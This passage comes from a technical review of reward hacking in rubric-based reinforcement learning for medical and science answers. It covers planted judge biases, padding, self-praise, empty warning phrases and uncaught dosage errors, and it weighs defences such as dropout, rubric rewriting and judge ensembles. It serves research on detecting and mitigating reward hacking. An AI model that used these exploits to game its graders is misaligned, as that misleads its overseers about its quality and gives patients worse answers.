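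Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's consensus score at between 0.91 and 0.97. These correlations are less impressive than they sound, because any two curves that climb early and then flatten will correlate strongly. Comparing their turning points is a harder test. In the weak medical runs, the gap peaked at the same checkpoint as the panel's score for the 7B and 14B policies, and 75 steps before it for the 32B policy. A developer who stopped training at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score on a 100-point scale, compared with up to 1.81 points for stopping at the training judge's peak.

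The researchers also checked two ways the signal could mislead. The gap could close because the answers written with the rubric got worse, but the panel scored those answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout the weak medical run, far above anything the policy achieved without the rubric. Longer answers could also close the gap if they were mostly predictable filler. Answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak medical judge and 2.8 times under the strong one, yet the gap stopped closing in the weak run.

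The gap tracks progress towards the rubric, so it cannot detect faults that the rubric leaves out. The evidence for it so far comes from one family of policies and two training judges.

### Shared developers and single runs

OpenAI made both training judges, one of the three panel members and the HealthBench grader. For the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, this overlap probably strengthens the finding. A credit counts as exploitation only if GPT-5.4 and the judges from Google and Anthropic all reject it. If GPT-5.4 shares some of GPT-4o-mini's leniency, it will accept some of the same faulty answers, which removes those credits from the count. Shared bias among OpenAI's models can therefore lower the exploitation rate but cannot raise it.

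The comparison between the two training judges is less secure. GPT-OSS-120B may share more mistakes with GPT-5.4 than GPT-4o-mini does, and the count would then make it look more accurate than it is. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take this seriously. A policy trained with a judge that imitated GPT-OSS-120B learned deceptive answers that won high scores from both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1. Counting the credits that both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected, regardless of GPT-5.4's vote, would show how much that vote matters. The comparison with medical experts provides some reassurance, though only for older models' answers. On a measure where 100 is a perfect match with the experts, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, about the same as the panel members (79.7 to 80.9), and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3.

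Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as a conservative lower bound on the exploitation that people would find. The unanimity rule does give a lower count than a majority vote would. But the count is a lower bound on the true number of wrong credits only if the outside judges are right whenever all three reject, and sometimes they aren't. Their unanimous rejections matched the medical experts' "fail" labels with a score of 80.5 on the same measure. If the three judges share a strict reading of certain criteria, some of the "wrong" credits were deserved. Constant strictness could explain a high rate, but it could explain a 26-point rise only if the policy's answers moved towards exactly those criteria.

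Each setting also had only one training run, so the published confidence intervals reflect the choice of evaluation prompts but not variation between runs. Gupta and Joshi list this result among several central ones in the field that depend on a single seed or a single pairing of policy and judge. Repetition across two domains and three model sizes partly makes up for this. The rise under the weak judge appeared in all four runs that used it, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Exact figures, such as the step at which quality peaked, are less reliable.

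### Planting a known bias in the judge

All of this evidence compares two sets of fallible judges, so some doubt remains about which of them changed. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by adding the fault themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, the policy trains on

training reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

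The clean score, between 0 and 1, comes from a judge that applies the rubric normally. A second judge checks for one planted feature and sets the bonus b to 1 if the answer has it and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words or stock phrases, a warm closing tone, praise of the answer within the answer, and a fixed layout. Because the researchers record the clean score and the bonus separately, they can see when the policy starts optimizing for the bonus.

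The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, with one planted feature per run. They dated the start of exploitation to the point where the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had both passed their thresholds. To avoid depending on one choice of thresholds, they tried twelve pairs and took the most frequent result.

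| Training prompts | Planted feature | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Exploitation begins at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Stock phrases | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was among good answers (those with a clean score above 0.5) and among the rest, early in training. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 means the feature is rarer in good answers. Within each set of prompts, the policy started exploiting the bias later when the ratio was lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature common in good answers spreads along with them, while one more common in bad answers must first overcome its association with lower clean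 scores. This is plausible, but it rests on only six runs. In two further runs, with a warm tone on VerInstruct and a fixed layout on HealthBench, the policy never exploited the bias, which the researchers attribute to those features being rare in those tasks. That explanation fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a policy must already produce a trick fairly often before training can reinforce it.

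Because of these delays, a single cross-judge check can miss a harmful bias if it comes too soon. An outside judge used only at step 400 of the HealthBench run with self-praise would have found little wrong, yet that bias did the most damage. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training on the clean score alone. It reached 44.4 when the planted feature was stock phrases and 43.2 when it was a warm tone, losing most of the benefit of training. With self-praise, it fell to 36.1, well below its starting score.

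A judge, Qwen3.5-27B, produced the clean score and also detected the planted features. The clean score can therefore reveal the planted bias but not any natural bias of that model. Two of the researchers graded a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the clean score by 0.095 on average. A bonus worth half the scale is also probably larger than most natural biases. When the researchers varied the bonus for stock phrases on HealthBench, the policy still exploited a smaller bonus but took longer to start, beginning at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.

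Known starting points can also be used to test detection methods. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads only the prompts, rubrics, answers and overall scores in the training log, and compares early answers with late ones to narrow down when a suspicious behavior started. It detected exploitation in all six runs and placed the start within 16 steps of the reference in five of them. In the sixth, where the fixed layout spread slowly, its estimate was 82 steps late. A simpler monitor that examined a few answers at each of 16 fixed points missed the exploitation in three runs. Because all six logs contained an exploited bias, the test doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without one.

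## Can a gain satisfy every judge and still make answers worse?

The outside judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments used the training rubrics, so they could reject credit that the training judge gave by mistake, but they could not penalize a fault that no criterion mentions. A new judge can change which criteria count as met, but not the criteria or their point values. If two answers differ only in something the rubric doesn't cover, every judge that applies the rubric exactly will reach the same verdicts on both.

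Answer D to the headache question hedged its diagnosis, listed real warning signs and scored 0.80. Suppose it had also said, "Ibuprofen is safe to take with blood thinners." This is false and could lead to serious bleeding, but none of the six criteria covers it, so the score would still be 0.80. Better judges would make fewer stray mistakes in applying the same criteria, so they would agree even more closely on 0.80.

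### The same panel with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for faults of this kind in the medical run with the strong training judge, where the exploitation rate had stayed low. They compared the final trained model's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On the 432 prompts where neither vote was a tie, removing the rubric switched 304 verdicts from the trained model to the untrained one and only 8 the other way.

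For the comparison without a rubric, each judge read the question and both answers, rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities, and then gave an overall rating. Each judge did this twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time, so that any preference for the first answer would cancel out. The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench conversations.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
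|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The reversal appeared with judges from three developers. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each preferred the untrained model on 68% to 73% of prompts, and each rated the trained answers more complete but less correct, relevant and concise.

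The conflict was milder on HealthBench. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained model on 68% of conversations when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 57% when judging without it. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. That could explain the verdicts with the rubric, but not the smaller drop in ratings without it, because those judges were not given a HealthBench rubric and the model had not been trained on one. A more likely reason is that the trained model's answers grew less on these conversations, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8 times.

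A stronger training judge limited the damage. When GPT-5.4 rated overall quality without the rubric, scores fell by 2.26 points in the medical run with the weak judge and by 0.95 in the one with the strong judge. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in the science run with the strong judge, which had the smallest drop of the four, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

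### Criteria that reward presence

To find out what earns points under the rubrics, the researchers had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Criteria that an answer meets by including particular content carried 90.2% of the total weight. About half of the total weight was on specific assertions, such as a stated mechanism or a named treatment. Checks that the answer is correct carried 3.6%, and bans on particular content carried 5.0%.

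HealthBench is less lopsided, with 76.1% of its weight on the presence of content. A separate count of criteria shows a similar split. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade 3,474 of the medical summaries that Google shows above search results, and about 30% of the 41,180 criteria described content to avoid.

During training, the weighted share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and banned-content criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was in safety-disclaimer criteria, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can meet these criteria with a stock sentence about consulting a doctor.

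Mahmoud and colleagues propose that a policy trained under such a rubric raises its score by adding relevant-looking content, and that each added claim risks an error that the rubric hardly penalizes. They tested parts of this explanation with correlations. Comparing different prompts would mislead, because hard prompts produce both low rubric scores and many errors. They therefore subtracted each prompt's average and checked whether, for the same prompt, checkpoints that met more criteria also gave longer answers or made more mistakes.

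| Measured in the same answers | Correlation with presence criteria met |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.53 |
| Number of factual claims | 0.44 |
| Number of incorrect claims | 0.20 |
| Share of claims that are incorrect | −0.01 |

The last row shows that answers that met more presence criteria contained more false claims because they made more claims, not because a larger share of their claims was false.

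These figures don't show that the rubric caused the decline, as the researchers acknowledge. Length, number of claims and number of criteria met all rose during training, so they would correlate even if none caused another. Subtracting each prompt's average removes differences between prompts but not this shared trend. A direct test would be to train a second policy on the same prompts with more weight on correctness and see whether the decline shrinks. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this reweighting as a next step.

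Giving correctness more weight might not be enough, however. The trained answers met slightly more of the correctness criteria than the untrained ones (39.1% against 36.2%), although the panel without a rubric rated them as less correct. Not every prompt has a correctness criterion, so the two results may concern different answers. A judge may also miss errors because a criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" gives it no facts to check, or because it is working through a long checklist.

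### Does the panel dislike long answers?

The judges without a rubric still had instructions to treat conciseness as one of the five qualities and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions may have caused part of the drop in the overall rating, much as the rubric caused the preference for the trained model.

Length also affects the rating for factual correctness, because the scale counts errors. An answer with one or two incorrect claims gets a 5, three or four a 3, and five or more a 1. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with ten claims gets a 5 and an answer with thirty gets a 3. Three false claims can do more harm than one, but a patient may also need some of the eighteen additional true claims in the longer answer.

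The bias could also run the other way. If these judges favour long answers by default, the instructions may only have offset that preference. Repeating the comparison with instructions that don't mention length, or asking physicians which answers they would rather give a patient, would help settle this, but Mahmoud and colleagues report neither. Their result establishes that the rubric determined which model won. It also gives fairly good reason to think that the trained answers were too long, but weaker evidence that they were worse for patients.

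### One error in an otherwise unchanged answer

Farrow and colleagues inserted errors into answers from OpenAI's o3. This avoids the problem of taste, because one answer in each pair has a known error that the other lacks. Each benchmark's own judge scored the answers, and the researchers did not train a policy.

The errors came from a list of 13 types, drawn from the literature and revised with clinicians. Two models independently decided which types could apply to an answer, and a type was used only if both agreed. Another model, working without the rubric, then made the edit. A program limited the size of the edit (a dosage error could delete at most six word fragments and add at most six). A further model checked that the intended error was present, that it could affect diagnosis or treatment, and that the text still read smoothly. An edit that failed was retried once.

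Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. One edit replaced paracetamol and ibuprofen with aspirin for pain from a child's ear infection. Both reviewers judged that this could change the patient's care, since aspirin can cause a dangerous reaction in children. Another edit attached an invented registry study to a correct statistic about hair transplants, and the reviewers disagreed about whether it could affect care. Reviewers agreed on 69% of pairs, and on 84% when the researchers excluded four types of edit that mostly add to a claim or strengthen it.

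On all three benchmarks, the error most often left the score unchanged. One of them, LiveMedBench, consists of clinical cases collected from the internet.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Error lowered the score | Score unchanged | Error raised the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

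HealthBench Professional has only about two criteria per task, against more than eleven on HealthBench, so an error has fewer chances to affect one.

Some of the score changes are noise. When Farrow and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the HealthBench pairs again on another day, 13% of pairs moved between the three outcomes. The score rose despite the error in 11.2% of pairs. If those increases were noise, and noise raises and lowers scores equally often, a similar number of the reductions were probably accidental too. The error itself would then have lowered the score in only about 20% of pairs.

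Changing the judge helped less than one might hope. On a similar set of 2,039 HealthBench pairs, the score stayed the same in 59.9% of cases with GPT-4.1 as judge, 51.6% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42.0% with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 had fewer ties partly because it scored the altered answer higher in 17.2% of pairs, about twice as often as either of the others. Gemini performed best, lowering the score for 39.8% of the errors and raising it for 8.6%. A majority vote of all three judges lowered the score for 33.8%, and a tie was still the most common outcome. Cross-judge validation would therefore have missed most of these errors, even with judges from three developers.

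### Which errors the rubrics catch

The types differ widely. The table shows the HealthBench results, the clinicians' reviews, and the share of altered answers for which the rubric had no question-specific criterion about the altered content. To calculate that share, three models labelled the criteria and the researchers took the majority label.

| Error type | Reviews saying it could change care | Error lowered the score | Score unchanged | No criterion on the point |
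|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage: advises waiting when the patient needs care | 100% | 73% | 24% | 24% |
| Treatment error: recommends something that contradicts the evidence | 94% | 61% | 34% | 45% |
| Missed contraindication: recommends a drug unsafe for this patient | 94% | 57% | 39% | 47% |
| Over-triage: urges emergency care for a minor complaint | 72% | 47% | 42% | 47% |
| Omission: leaves out a necessary step or safeguard | 94% | 34% | 56% | 35% |
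| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31% | 56% | 41% |
| Overgeneralisation: extends a finding beyond the group it came from | 67% | 20% | 70% | 64% |
| Dosage error: right treatment, wrong dose or schedule | 100% | 20% | 69% | 72% |
| Additional diagnosis: adds one without grounds | 72% | 19% | 67% | 80% |
| Evidence fabrication: cites an invented study or guideline | 50% | 19% | 66% | 95% |
| Overconfidence: turns justified doubt into certainty | 67% | 18% | 73% | 79% |
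| Threshold error: gives the wrong cut-off for acting | 100% | 16% | 72% | 88% |
| Failure to seek information (only 6 scored pairs) | 56% | 0% | 67% | 33% |

The clinicians' figures rest on 18 reviews per type, so small differences between them mean little. But in every review of a dosage or threshold error, the clinicians said the error could change care, and the rubrics did little better than chance on both types. A physician writing a rubric for a question about chest pain can foresee that a bad answer might tell the patient to wait, but can't foresee every number an answer might contain.

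Farrow and colleagues conclude that coverage is the main limit on what rubrics detect, but it appears not to be the only one. Even on criteria that concerned the altered content, the original answer won only about 22 percentage points more often than the altered one. The labelling may be part of the reason, because it counted a criterion as relevant to a dosage error if it named the drug, even if it didn't specify a dose.

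Longer rubrics alone do not solve this problem. Across HealthBench questions, rubrics with more criteria produced fewer ties, but they broke many of those ties in the wrong direction. When the score changed, it changed in the right direction 88% of the time for the shortest rubrics and 68% for the longest.

These errors were planted, and a rubric may catch a policy's own mistakes more or less easily. But GRPO compares the scores of answers to the same prompt, so if a correct dose and a wrong one earn the same score, training doesn't favor the correct one.

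### Adding criteria or looking things up

The researchers wrote a criterion worth −7 points for each type of error they had inserted, and had GPT-4.1 apply all 13 criteria to the original and altered answers. Using the matching criterion, GPT-4.1 caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence, 86.4% of over-triage and 61.8% of treatment errors, but only 30.8% of dosage errors, 16.7% of threshold errors and 2.2% of omissions. Naming a type of error helps little if the judge doesn't know the correct number or doesn't notice what is missing.

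The best of these results is also misleading. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 altered answers with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 marked 29 of the 30 as fabricated. With real studies from before 2024, it did so in 8 of 10 cases. It apparently reacted more to the presence of a detailed citation than to whether the study existed. A policy trained against this criterion could learn to stop citing research.

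A judge that looks claims up relies less on what it already knows. In a further test, GPT-4.1 split each answer into about 32 claims, turned each claim into a Google search and checked whether the results supported it. The test covered 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally and excluded omissions, which leave no claim to check. The system extracted the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of pairs and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of all errors. It did especially well on invented evidence and wrong doses.

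However, the check also flagged the original text in 55.3% of pairs. Some of these flags may be correct, since nobody had verified o3's original answers. But a check that flags more than half of the unaltered passages can't yet serve as evidence that a model has become less accurate.

A developer can also test the rubric itself by changing it while keeping the answers and the judge fixed. Dixit and Hosseini (2026, *Are We Grading Properly?*) found that known kinds of rubric fault were common in three clinical benchmarks. One fault is a criterion that bundles several demands, which they split into equally weighted parts. Suppose a criterion worth 8 points requires an answer to tell the user to stop ibuprofen and to see a doctor. An answer that only tells the user to stop ibuprofen earns nothing from a strict judge and perhaps all 8 points from a lenient one. After the split, it earns 4 from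 both. Splitting thus removes one weakness in judges that policies exploit, but it cannot add a demand that the original rubric lacked. Dixit and Hosseini used language models to find the faults, and the fault rates varied so much between models that they also report the consensus of five models.

### Charging for length

HealthBench Professional addresses padding through the scoring formula. OpenAI built it from 525 tasks that physicians wrote around clinical work, such as treatment decisions, documentation and literature questions. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of the benchmark, an answer loses 1.47 points on a 100-point scale for every 500 characters beyond 2,000:

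adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

An answer of 3,500 characters with a raw score of 60 loses 1.47 × 3 = 4.41 points and ends at 55.59. *InclusionMed* (2026), a set of healthcare benchmarks that includes this one, describes applying the adjustment to each answer before averaging. The order matters if shorter answers receive no bonus. For example, answers of 1,000 and 3,000 characters average 2,000, which would incur no penalty, but the 3,000-character answer loses 2.94 points when adjusted separately.

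The length penalty is close to the number of points that extra length adds by itself. OpenMFM reports that raising the verbosity setting from low to medium added about 1,300 characters and 3.9 raw points, of which the formula subtracts 3.8.

Applying the same length penalty to the strong medical run of Mahmoud and colleagues shows roughly how much it would correct. On HealthBench, the policy's score rose from 21.2 to 30.8 while its average answer grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The adjusted scores would be about 21.0 and 26.6, reducing the gain from 9.6 points to 5.6. On the training rubrics, the share of the rubric weight that the policy met rose from 29.2% to 42.7%, while its answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The penalty would remove about 11 of those 13.5 points. The trained model would still score slightly higher, although the panel without a rubric preferred the untrained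 one. OpenAI set the penalty for other prompts and rubrics, so a different rate might suit these better.

Under a higher length penalty, a policy would still gain by adding any sentence that meets a criterion. At 1.47 points per 500 characters, added text raises the score if it earns more than one point per 340 characters. The empty sentence from the headache example, "Keep an eye out for any warning signs.", is 38 characters long. In an answer already over the limit, it would lose about 0.1 points to the penalty and earn 30 from the faulty judge. The penalty deters text that meets no criterion, which is most of what people mean by padding, but it has almost no effect on short phrases that exploit a judge's mistake. It has even less effect on false statements, since changing a dose from 400 mg to 4,000 mg adds only two characters.

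## Can several training judges or a changing rubric prevent overfitting?

The empty warning sentence still raises the reward despite a length penalty because the same judge applies the same criterion at every training step. Developers can make such tricks less reliable by changing the criteria from step to step or by using several judges to set the reward. They can combine either change with a stronger training judge or with stopping training when the self-internalization gap peaks.

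### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, leaves a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every step. The judge still marks all the criteria in one call, so there are no extra judging costs. A program then calculates the score from the criteria it has kept, always at least three:

reward = (points of the kept criteria that the answer meets) ÷ (points of all kept criteria)

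The next step brings a new random draw, and tests always use the full rubric.

All 16 answers to a prompt share one draw of criteria. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so with separate draws an answer could outscore the others merely because its draw left out the criteria it failed. Sharing the draw also gives every score in the group the same denominator, which cancels when GRPO standardizes the scores.

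The headache rubric shows how this affects a trick. Dropping half of its six criteria leaves one of 20 possible sets of three. Under the faulty judge, the four answers' scores differ on only two criteria, the one on warning signs (+9) and the one on false certainty (−6).

| Which of the two remain | Draws | Advantage of B (hedged) | Advantage of C (false certainty, empty warning) | Advantage of D (hedged, real warning signs) |
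|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | −0.28 | +0.28 | +1.39 |
| Warning signs only | 6 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| False certainty only | 6 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Neither | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average with dropout | 20 | −0.06 | +0.06 | +0.88 |
| Without dropout | – | −0.28 | +0.28 | +1.39 |

The empty sentence still pays on average, but C loses four fifths of its advantage and D loses little more than a third. Other rubrics would give other ratios. The general analysis by Yang and colleagues covers the scores before GRPO divides them by the standard deviation. At that stage, a dropout rate f multiplies every answer's average advantage by the same factor, 1 − f, and adds noise with variance

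f(1 − f) × Σ w²δ²

Here w is a criterion's weight and δ is the difference between the answer's verdict on it and the group's average verdict. The noise is largest for an answer whose lead comes from one heavily weighted criterion, and noisy updates should slow the policy's progress towards such answers. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

Randomly dropping criteria helps less when several of them require the same thing. One rubric in the training data, about a childhood elbow injury, has three criteria that all require the answer to say that the injury becomes rare in older children. If each criterion is dropped independently half the time, that sentence still earns points in seven draws out of eight. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording before training and keeps or drops each group whole, so the requirement disappears in half of the draws.

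### Dropout or stopping early?

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the outside judge. They tested the medical policies on HealthBench-Hard and the science policies on 368 questions from the ResearchQA benchmark. Without dropout, Sonnet's score for the largest medical policy peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%.

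The table gives Sonnet's highest score in each run, followed by its average over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and domain | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2, then 28.2 | 30.9, then 29.2 | 31.5, then 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5, then 50.4 | 69.4, then 56.8 | 69.8, then 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9, then 23.2 | 28.0, then 23.9 | 28.8, then 26.2 |
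| 4B, science | 63.2, then 41.6 | 62.6, then 47.0 | 63.4, then 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8, then 16.3 | 20.1, then 18.0 | 19.8, then 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3, then 34.4 | 53.6, then 36.8 | 52.3, then 37.8 |

For the 8B policies, dropping half the criteria raised the late average by about 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. But the peaks barely changed, and no late average with dropout reached the peak of the corresponding run without it. Training without dropout, checking regularly with Sonnet and keeping the best checkpoint therefore works better than training to the end with dropout. The difference is 10 points for the 8B science policy.

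Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't see the peak, because GPT-4o-mini's score doesn't show it. Other training signals may not help either. *EvalStop* (2026), which compares stopping rules for training with reward models, found that a rule based on training loss alone caught only 38.3% of the runs in which the model was exploiting its reward and halted 24.7% of the healthy runs.

Some evidence suggests that dropout does more than delay the decline. When Yang and colleagues extended the 8B runs to two full passes through the training data, the run with dropout stayed ahead. They also compared runs at points where the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, was making equally many mistakes by Sonnet's standard. When GPT-4o-mini was wrongly crediting 40% of all medical criteria by that standard, Sonnet scored the run with half the criteria dropped at 31.3% and the run without dropout at 28.5%.

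The medical gains are less certain than they appear in the table. The researchers repeated only one of these dropout settings, the 4B medical policy with half the criteria dropped. Its late average was 26.2 in one run, the figure in the table, and 23.1 in the other, which is level with no dropout. Two runs with the same settings can therefore differ by more than the entire medical gain at 8B. The 7-point science gain is harder to attribute to variation between runs, and 11 of the 12 dropout runs in the table finished above their baseline, while the other finished level with it.

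Block Dropout raised the late average further in all six combinations of size and domain, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest of these gains has the same weakness, because it comes from comparing the second 4B medical run of each method. In the first runs, Block Dropout scored lower than ordinary dropout, 25.1 to 26.2.

Even where dropout helped, most of the training judge's mistakes remained. Late in the 8B medical run with half the criteria dropped, the criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited but Sonnet rejected made up 37.2% of the total, compared with 40.4% without dropout.

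### Rewriting the rubric during training

Dropout can temporarily remove criteria from a rubric but can't add missing ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) raises this objection to methods that act only during training, and proposes repairing rubrics before training. Some developers write new criteria as the policy changes. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, *DR Tulu*'s (2025) developers kept adding negative criteria for tricks that the research assistant picked up during training.

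*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a reference answer to decide how to change the rubric. GPT-4.1 wrote one for every prompt before training. At each step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with the reference. If the policy's answer exploits a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds one that reduces the whole reward to zero when an answer violates it. Otherwise, the judge turns the most important difference between the two answers into a sharper criterion. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only "a script", and the policy wrote Python code. The new criterion excluded programming scripts.

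With a fixed rubric, the policy's win rate against GPT-4.1's answers peaked around step 100 and then declined. With rubric rewriting, it was still improving at step 300 and reached 47%. Gemini 3 Pro judged these comparisons, but it had also helped select the reference answers that guided the rewriting, so it wasn't a fully independent judge. The policy also scored higher on Arena-Hard-2.0, an external benchmark, with rewriting (10.7) than with the fixed rubric (2.0).

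The method depends on the reference answers. Stronger judges agreed with 95.2% of the training judge's decisions about exploitation when the training judge had a reference answer, and 65.3% when it didn't. Without reference answers, training produced lower scores than training with the fixed rubric on two of the three benchmarks. Li and colleagues worked on instruction following. To use the method, a medical developer would first need reference answers that are safe to copy.

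### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers had already tried combining several graders when most graders were reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with five proxy reward models instead of one. It compared three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

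Suppose that all five models give an ordinary answer 2.5, while four give an exploit 2 and the fifth, which has a weakness, gives it 7. Averaging the scores gives the exploit 3, so it beats the ordinary answer. Taking the lowest score gives it 2, so it loses. Subtracting half the variance from the average also makes it lose, because its variance is 4 and its score becomes 3 − 2 = 1.

The results followed this pattern in best-of-n sampling. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, the average still led to overoptimization, but the two cautious methods showed none with up to 12,500 candidates per prompt. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods prevented overoptimization only when combined with a small penalty for distance from the initial model.

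All three methods fail if every member has the same weakness. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with human preference labels. The team pretrained five language models differing only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times to get 25 reward models. Reward models that shared a pretrained model gave higher scores to each other's top-scoring answers than the others did. Ensembles built from different pretrained models also worked better. In best-of-n summarization, the summaries they chose beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

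Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared errors. Lists made up about 8% of dialogue answers in the preference data but about half after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length. Each member rewarded these changes, so a cautious method had no disagreement to act on. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) have since proved in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that adding members to an average removes their independent errors but leaves any bias they share.

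Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the choice of evaluator affected how much of the problem they detected. They measured more decline during reinforcement learning when the evaluator was PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on the preference data, than when it was a large reward model fine-tuned on the same data as the ensemble.

### Two rubric judges in one reward

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to rubrics in *Judging the Judges*. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical prompts with each of five judges separately. With GPT-4o-mini as evaluator, the resulting policies scored between 29.6 and 33.9 on the English part of HealthBench, up from 25.7 before training. Averaging two judges didn't beat the best one. The policy trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite together scored 30.7, compared with 33.8 when DeepSeek was the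 only judge.

Their method, RaRE, changes the average in two ways. Each judge reads the whole rubric and rates the answer from 1 to 5. RaRE takes the probabilities the judge assigns to the five ratings and calculates their mean E and variance V. The judge's weight is c = 1/(1 + V), so a judge that hesitates between ratings counts for less. For two judges,

reward = (c₁E₁ + c₂E₂) ÷ (5 × (c₁ + c₂))

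Here is an invented example:

| Judge | Probabilities | E | V | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% on 4, 10% on 5 | 4.1 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| Second | 25% on 2, 50% on 3, 25% on 4 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The reward is (0.92 × 4.1 + 0.67 × 3.0) ÷ (5 × 1.59), or about 0.73. A plain average would give 0.71.

RaRE then checks how far apart the two ratings are. In the medical runs, it removed an answer if they differed by more than 30% of the scale's range, which is 1.2 points. The gap here is 1.1, so the answer stays. If the second judge's mean had been 2.8, RaRE would have removed the answer and given it the average reward of the answers that remained in its group. Its advantage would then be zero, so training would not make it more or less probable.

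The second step matters because a judge can be confidently wrong. In later runs with a newer DeepSeek model, one prompt asked if it is acceptable to overrule a girl who refuses to give her mother bone marrow. The rubric required a no, but the policy answered yes. GPT-4o-mini gave the answer a mean rating of 4.99, and DeepSeek gave it 1.96. A mean of 4.99 implies that GPT-4o-mini was almost certain, so weighting by confidence would still have given the answer a reward of about 0.69 or more.

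RaRE removed about a quarter of the 25,600 answers from four such runs, and GPT-4o-mini had rated 99.61% of the removed answers higher than DeepSeek had. In practice, the filter mostly discards answers that GPT-4o-mini rates far more generously than DeepSeek does. It withholds the reward for these answers, whereas taking the lower of the two ratings would penalize them. Liu and colleagues warn that the filter may also discard cases in which only one judge has noticed a danger.

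With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as judges, confidence weighting alone gave a HealthBench score of 33.0, lower than training with either judge by itself. Adding the filter raised the score to 36.4. When GPT-4o-mini alone set the reward and DeepSeek only identified disagreements, the score was 34.2, so the gain seems to need both the weighting and the filter.

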